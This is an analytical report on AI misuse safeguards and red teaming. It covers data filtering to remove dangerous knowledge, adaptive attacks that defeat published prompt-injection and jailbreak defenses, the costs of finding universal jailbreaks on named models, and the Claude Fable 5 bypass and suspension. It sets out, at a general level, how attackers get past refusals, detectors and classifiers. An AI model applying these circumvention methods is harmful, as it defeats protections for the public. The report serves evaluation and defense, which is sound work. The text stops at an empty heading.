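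A model can learn from small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents, though its developers had tried to train it only on English. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a news story with two sentences about medicine could stay in the data without those sentences. With this filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30.

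The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, while other subjects were unaffected. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but the drop in biology shows that filtering can also remove useful knowledge that overlaps with its target. A filter that removed enough virology to hinder a weapons maker would also make the model less useful to vaccine developers.

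Rathi and Radford tested whether removing knowledge also makes a model worse at refusing, since it may not recognize a dangerous subject. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. Models trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Models trained with whole documents removed generalized badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

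Their explanation is that a filtered model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is easy. The same models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse the whole filtered subject, but would struggle to make it refuse one part and discuss another.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to avoid having to choose between keeping sensitive knowledge and deleting it. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and train it on documents about that subject. Deleting the module removes most of the model's ability in that subject. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted researchers.

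In a model with 800 million parameters, this worked about as well as filtering on all four subjects tested (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language). It took one training run instead of five, and it worked much better than filtering when many documents lacked labels. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test used only half a million tokens per subject. The researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the lost ability from either kind of model.

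### Information in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did not, because that method disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining the two methods defends against more attacks than either alone, but no defense the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

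This limit matters more now that models can search the web. If a simple search finds the information, the model adds little that the user couldn't have found directly. The danger is greater when the facts are public but scattered, and the hard part is combining and applying them.

The same property can be useful for closed models. A company could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for users it trusts.

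### Harms that are behaviors, not facts

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and general willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues describe work by Maini and colleagues, who filtered toxic and other harmful text from the training data and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. A model may need some exposure to harmful text in training to recognize and avoid it.

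O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how precise the harmful output has to be. Instructions for growing a virus depend on exact facts that appear in relatively few documents, so removing those documents removes the ability. An insult or a fraudulent email needs only ordinary words and a general idea of how people behave, which a model can learn from almost any text. This hypothesis fits the available evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

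### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking lies somewhere between the two, since it requires both technical facts and general skill in reading and writing code. The Chinese company Moonshot published a rare measurement of how much filtering can reduce hacking ability in a leading open-weight model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights in late 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

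| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, compared with 57.2 for the unfiltered version. It therefore kept more than four-fifths of the improvement in hacking without the material that Moonshot removed.

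Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot hadn't set out to train its model to hack. Moonshot noticed the ability growing as training continued, and traced it to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same abilities as fixing one: following what the code does, guessing where it fails, testing the guess and trying again. A company can't filter those abilities out of a model it wants to sell for programming.

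The test prompts also contained much of the knowledge that filtering might have removed. For each task, the model received the program's source code and a short hint about the flaw, and had three attempts. In supplying this information, the test resembles the biology questions with the abstract attached, on which filtered models also did well. Filtering might have had a larger effect if the model had to find an unknown flaw without a hint, or a smaller one if general programming skill matters even more for that task.

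Moonshot also applied its filter late. Its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so the model still contains whatever K3 learned about security in its original pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* kept the unwanted material out from the first step of training. The Kimi result is therefore evidence about removing data from the later stages of training, and doesn't show how well a model trained from scratch without security material would hack.

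Other developers have published less. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had explained exactly what it removed or how well the filter worked. Reflection AI names the categories it filtered for Beam, but gives no comparison with an unfiltered model.

According to Maier, Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending what the best available models can do in cyberattacks, not to make the model safe. The company argues that open models help defenders check old software that nobody else reviews. By its standard, the cuts made a difference, because K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's open model on the test and would have scored higher without them. But K3.1 Pro can still exploit four out of five known flaws, which makes it a capable tool for an attacker, and someone with enough computing power could fine-tune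 it on the security material that Moonshot left out.

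## Red-team exercises: what finding, or not finding, a failure shows

Red teamers who get a harmful answer have found a failure in the system. How much it shows when they find none depends on how hard they tried and whether real attackers would try the same things.

### The statistics of a clean result

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get a harmful answer, and every attempt fails. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

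**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound per attempt | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If 3,000 red-team attempts produce no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one.

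Red teamers' attempts are rarely independent, because people tend to try small variations on one idea. If 3,000 attempts consist of 300 ideas in ten versions each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test provides only as much evidence as 300 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 1%. A judge that misses a quarter of harmful answers also raises the bound by a third.

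The more serious problem is that the bound applies only to attackers who choose their attempts the way the testers did, and real attackers adapt. Suppose an attack involves four choices with ten options each, and only one of the 10,000 combinations works. A test of 3,000 random combinations would miss it 74% of the time. But if the system's responses revealed whether each choice was right, an attacker would need at most 40 attempts. Real systems reveal less than that, but a partial answer or a change in the wording of a refusal can still help.

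Attackers can also reuse what they find. Someone who needs a thousand attempts to discover a universal jailbreak may then succeed on almost every later attempt, and can share the method with others. A 0.1% success rate would apply only to the search for the jailbreak, so a million attempts could produce far more than 1,000 successes.

### Retesting 12 published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, retested 12 published defenses with stronger attacks. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. Those tests typically used fixed collections of known attacks, or automated searches that had little computing power and didn't account for how the defense worked. In the new tests, people and programs tailored their attacks to each defense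 and had plenty of computing power.

| Kind of defense | Defenses | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
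| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The clearest comparisons use the same benchmark for fixed and adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

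Only two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks, so most of this evidence bears only indirectly on misuse. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. The results against jailbreaks were just as bad, with attack success rates of up to 98% for RPO and 100% for Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers is the original form of the circuit-breaking technique that O'Brien and colleagues compared with data filtering.

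The attackers also had advantages that an ordinary user might lack. When they attacked a detector, for example, their search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Knowing how a defense worked helped too, but keeping the design secret was not enough to stop the attack. Against MELON, the search succeeded 95% of the time with full information about the design and 76% of the time with none.

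Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect models against new ones. They point out that in image recognition, the only training that gave meaningful protection kept generating new attacks against the current model. IH-Challenge later used that approach for language models and reduced successful attacks without eliminating them.

A defense that passes an automated search can still have failures that people find. More than 500 people took part in an online contest against some of the defenses. The contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Hundreds of people were competing with one program, so this doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the search.

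Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defense robust. At most, it can show that a serious attempt to break the defense failed. They chose not to study how hard each defense was to break, because they hold that a defense should withstand any attacker with realistic resources. By that standard, a defense that costs $10 to break and one that costs $10,000 have both failed, but the difference in cost could determine whether most would-be attackers succeed.

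### Measuring effort in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Red teamers at the institute, a government body, posed as attackers and found one in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made one leading model answer requests about biological misuse. Getting similar answers from another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

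This fortyfold increase comes from only two unnamed models. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak partly because attackers could use a published weakness, and it might have taken hours without one. The next attacker could likewise need only minutes to jailbreak the second model if someone published the method that worked on it. The time to a first success therefore depends on what attackers already know as well as on the safeguards.

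Differences within a single model are better evidence that safeguards matter, because the model's general ability stays the same. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that the institute took five hours to break a model for biological misuse and 10 minutes to break the same model for other harmful requests. Developers have concentrated their defenses on biology. It may also be easier to protect, because fewer of the dangerous requests have legitimate uses.

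Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If someone finds a jailbreak for an open-weight model, the developer can't fix the copies that other people are running.

Later tests show that experts could still jailbreak some leading models within hours in 2026. In April, the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The test therefore does not show whether the released version had a failure.

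In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Do more capable models resist better?

The UK institute found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it sees through disguised requests. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often they gave in to attacks from a public contest. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

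The comparison mixes models from developers that put very different amounts of effort into safeguards, which could hide a real effect of capability. It still shows that capability is a poor guide to how well a released model will resist attack. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defenses.

A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards don't improve with it. The institute gives the example of a conversation in a language or encoding that the model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't. In Wei and colleagues' terms, such a system lacks safety-capability parity.

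Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning before answering makes models harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI, a California research nonprofit, ran its tests at high reasoning levels because it considers models harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes joint research by Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford that challenges this assumption. Both could be right about different attacks, since longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect a disguised request but also gives an attacker more to manipulate.

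### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The UK institute published its timings without naming the models, and different models faced different attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a ranking of named models, all tested in the same way. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 known jailbreak techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Seventeen of them change the input form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image.

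The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations drawn largely at random and 500 that an experienced red teamer put together. They allowed only one change of input form per attack, because models tended not to understand requests with several such changes.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half stated a harmful aim openly, and the other half asked for technical information that is dangerous in itself. To save money, the researchers tested the attacks in three stages:

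1. They tried every attack on eight requests per area, and kept it for that model and area if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one area.

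| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. But the expert succeeded most in the same areas as the random search, which suggests that a low-effort random test can show where a model is weak, even if it understates how weak the model is.

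Newer models were not always safer. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

### How FAR.AI estimated the costs

The costs in the table are averages, which Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing their spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, so they also estimated the cost of searching until the first success:

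**cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried × attempts per attack**

They increased the estimate where successful attacks were near-copies of one another, because a pool with ten versions of one good idea is harder to search than one with ten different ideas. They then compared an attacker who screens attacks on a few requests with one who tests every attack in full. The table shows the range across all areas except biology, where they found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models.

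| Attacker | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens attacks first | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Tests every attack in full | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | Over $14,200 |

The models rank in the same order under both measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed attacker. By the average measure, breaking the strongest models costs at least 240 times as much as breaking Grok. For an attacker who tests every attack in full, the minimum cost of breaking the strongest models is only about twice the highest cost for Gemini.

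The figure of over $14,000 also differs in kind from the others, because it comes from a test in which no attack succeeded. The formula would then give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three and assumed that the pool contained three successes, the largest average number reasonably compatible with finding none. The resulting minimum depends partly on how much FAR.AI tested. Testing twice as many attacks without success would have roughly doubled it, even though the models were the same.

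By the same rule, if the 1,000 random attacks are treated as a simple random sample and none is a universal jailbreak, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. With 100 million combinations, that is up to 300,000.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers, mainly because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, which are the ones that had clean results. The tests also covered only conversations, not tasks in which a model acts as an agent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the organization's announcement, cautions that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety".

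Tests of OpenAI's models show how much these omissions could matter. The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but FAR.AI found none about two months later. OpenAI's updates may have removed the vulnerability, or FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks may have missed it. Penligent, a security company, reports that according to OpenAI's safety documentation, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

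If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, six hours of work costs $1,200, plus computing. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is much higher because it assumes someone who searches the organization's pool of attacks without learning from the results.

The automated scoring could have missed some universal jailbreaks. Three automated evaluators had to agree that an answer was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. On 600 responses that people had also labeled, the system counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed the same share throughout, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. In biology, where it missed 33%, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average.

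This may help explain why none of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same system found ten in Grok 4.3, and it may miss fewer answers when a strong jailbreak makes them long and detailed. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect the ranking. That is plausible for differences as large as 63 versus zero, but the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

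The evaluators also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that the company tests for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection.

The objection has some force, because an attack that elicits a detailed but wrong procedure counts as a success on the leaderboard but may be of little use to an attacker. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to recent research, the loss of quality from jailbreaking disappears as models become more capable. The evidence is mixed, since one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on science questions by more than half in Anthropic's tests. But the leaderboard already focuses on severe kinds of misuse, and differences in severity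 would not explain why the same attacks worked on Gemini and failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI also turned its test into a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", which requires that a model not reliably help with weapons or cyberattacks when someone uses these known techniques or easily discovered combinations. By design, failing the standard reveals a weakness that competitors have already shown how to avoid, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to anything the test omitted. Timm and colleagues recommend layered defenses, including monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity and separate filters for inputs and outputs. They suggest that the filters handle common encodings and text inside images.

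### Claims that red teaming can support

A single successful attack shows that a particular version of a system can fail, provided that others can reproduce it and the answer is actually harmful. The finding can quickly become outdated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. After a fix, testers need to repeat the attack, preferably with variations, because blocking the reported prompt may leave the underlying weakness in place.

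Red teaming can also establish how much effort it took to find a failure under stated conditions, which need to include the attackers' skill, their access to the system, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Seven expert hours, $58 of automated search and 1,700 hours of a bug bounty all measure effort, but readers can't compare them without knowing how the attackers worked.

A fair comparison needs the same attackers, attacks and scoring for each system. Public contests approximate this. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants in a November 2026 contest broke the most resistant of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%.

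On Gray Swan's separate test of safeguards against chemical misuse, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. On the biological test, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These gaps are much smaller than the one between OpenAI's and Google's models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. However, Gray Swan tested newer models, and succeeding on a single request is much easier than finding a method that works on three-quarters of them. How far apart the two developers appear may therefore depend on the measure.

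FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models without accounting for over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests both whether refusals withstand common attacks and whether models still answer harmless requests.

### Does it help if every system can be broken?

The UK institute's record suggests that anyone with enough skill and time can break any system. FAR.AI's costs suggest that a developer willing to invest can make breaking a system a hundred times more expensive. These findings are compatible, because every system can have a jailbreak even if some make it much harder to find.

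The evidence that every system has a universal jailbreak is strong but incomplete. The institute's experts found one in every system they had tested by late 2025, and later in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Red teaming found none in the final version of Anthropic's newer classifiers, but it would be reckless to assume that any system has none.

There is also good evidence that investment raises the price of an attack, but the hundredfold figure is fragile. It compares a measured cost with a minimum inferred from a search that found nothing, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't learn. Neither organization measured what developers spent. They inferred the effect of investment from the defenses companies deployed and how long the companies had been improving them. The UK institute's finding that one model was much harder to break in biology than in other areas makes that inference more convincing.

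Making jailbreaks harder and more expensive to find should stop people with little money, skill or patience, and it gives the developer more time to notice and ban the others. It does much less against a state or a well-funded group, for which $14,000 is a trivial sum. A universal jailbreak also needs to be found only once. If the finder shares it, others can use it with almost no money or effort until the developer blocks it.

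*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If several models are capable enough for the task, the lowest price among them is the one that matters, and in FAR.AI's tests that was $58. Strong safeguards on the other models would then keep from attackers only the abilities that the least protected model lacks.

The UK institute accepts that this protection is temporary, because the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly and some later developers will not safeguard their models well. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies could use that time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers can find them.

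## Deployed systems: safeguards and misuse after release

People can keep attacking a released model after scheduled red teaming ends, for as long as the model is available. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after extensive red teaming. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards, and the US government's response took the model offline for 19 days.

### What the safeguards protected

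Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners, mainly for defending important software. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic checks Fable 5's traffic for hacking with a probe and a second classifier, modeled on its earlier constitutional classifiers. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

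A successful jailbreak therefore gives an attacker the difference in capability between the two models. In a test of writing working exploits for known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. An attacker who triggers Fable 5's classifiers still gets help, but only at the level of Opus 4.8.

In another test, on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. These were ordinary test runs, so they are weak evidence of how the classifiers handle someone trying to evade them.

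Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier launch. Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop those 99.

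Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Anthropic chose tasks that two older models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of hacking skill. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

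### The bypass and the suspension

The first public claim of a Fable 5 jailbreak came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had used prompts to get around the model's refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

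Amazon's finding had much greater consequences. Its researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the concern directly to White House officials, according to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*.

On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The ban was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

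Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognize the reported behavior. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On June 26, the government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

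The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Nasr and colleagues retested published defenses and found that blocking known attacks is poor evidence of resistance to new ones. Anthropic's announcement also gives no rate for the extra false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether the fix was worthwhile. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking before the suspension.

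### How serious was the bypass?

The government cited national security and described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS reports that officials had heard of successful jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, which had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

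Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the order gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

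Anthropic later tested this comparison in more detail. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, an attacker could have obtained everything in Amazon's report elsewhere. But the results cover only the outputs in that report. Someone using the same technique on harder targets might have obtained help that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 could give. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but doesn't explain in its announcement how thoroughly it checked.

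The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers are meant to do, with four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing | Block |
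| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

Identifying the vulnerabilities is classed as low-risk, but writing an exploit is classed as high-risk. The attacker gained little, but the finding was more serious if we judge it by whether the safeguards blocked what Anthropic wanted them to block.

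Outside experts disagreed, partly because they were judging different things. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*). Anthropic accepts that the bypass happened but disputes its severity. It says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In late June, CNAS considered the severity of the bypass unresolved.

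Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That approval doesn't settle whether the original bypass was harmless either, because the system officials approved had a new classifier.

A temporary suspension is easier to defend when nobody yet knows how serious a jailbreak is and the model is unusually capable. But a general rule of recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would, as Anthropic argued, essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new ones. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, a former export-control official, warning of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Bove (2026),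 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a "fragile truce".

### "No universal jailbreak" and the UK institute's result

Throughout the dispute, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but its own model card describes a jailbreak by the UK institute that sounds fairly broad. Within a few hours, the institute's red teamers could get the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long attack.

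The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's model card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". Its test tasks included compromising a target system and developing ransomware, which can take many steps. The institute's method worked across several subjects but did not work reliably through a whole task.

CNAS uses a looser definition, under which a jailbreak is universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests. The institute's method might meet this definition for single questions, but the model card doesn't give the number or share of questions it worked on. CNAS also reports that the jailbreak extended to agent tasks within days, but leaves out the institute's caveat that this worked only sometimes.

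The institute cautioned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time it needed does not show how Fable 5 compares with other models. The institute was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model, so the lack of a known universal jailbreak on June 9 was partly due to when the testing stopped. Anthropic still knew of none on June 30, and FAR.AI found none with its fixed set of attacks in the tests it published in July.

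Anthropic trained its classifiers mainly on long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. That may be why the institute found it easier to get past the safeguards with single questions. Focusing on long tasks is reasonable if a hacker needs the model to do the work, but it gives less protection against an expert who needs help with only one difficult step.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

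Anthropic is developing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to make such disputes easier to settle. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
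| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist work to find and remains confidential | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or easy to use it is.

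Anthropic measures the gain against existing tools to capture the harm that a jailbreak adds. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would also score zero if weaker models could produce everything it revealed.

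This baseline also has a drawback, because each time a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model become less severe by definition. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, can exploit most of the known flaws in the company's own test. A low score then means that fixing one model would achieve little by itself, but the ability may still be harmful.

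CNAS proposes a similar scale with its own four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the results are, with a low rating for abilities that are already available. "Depth" distinguishes jailbreaks that work for single questions from those that work for conversations or long agent tasks. This distinction is needed to describe the UK institute's result, but Anthropic's scale has no separate criterion for it.

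The two proposals also differ over who should do the scoring. Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide how quickly to respond to a new jailbreak. CNAS wants US government agencies to reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and rate the risk. Government testing would have helped in June, when the main evidence that weaker models could match Fable 5's results came from the company whose product was at stake.

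### Reporting a jailbreak

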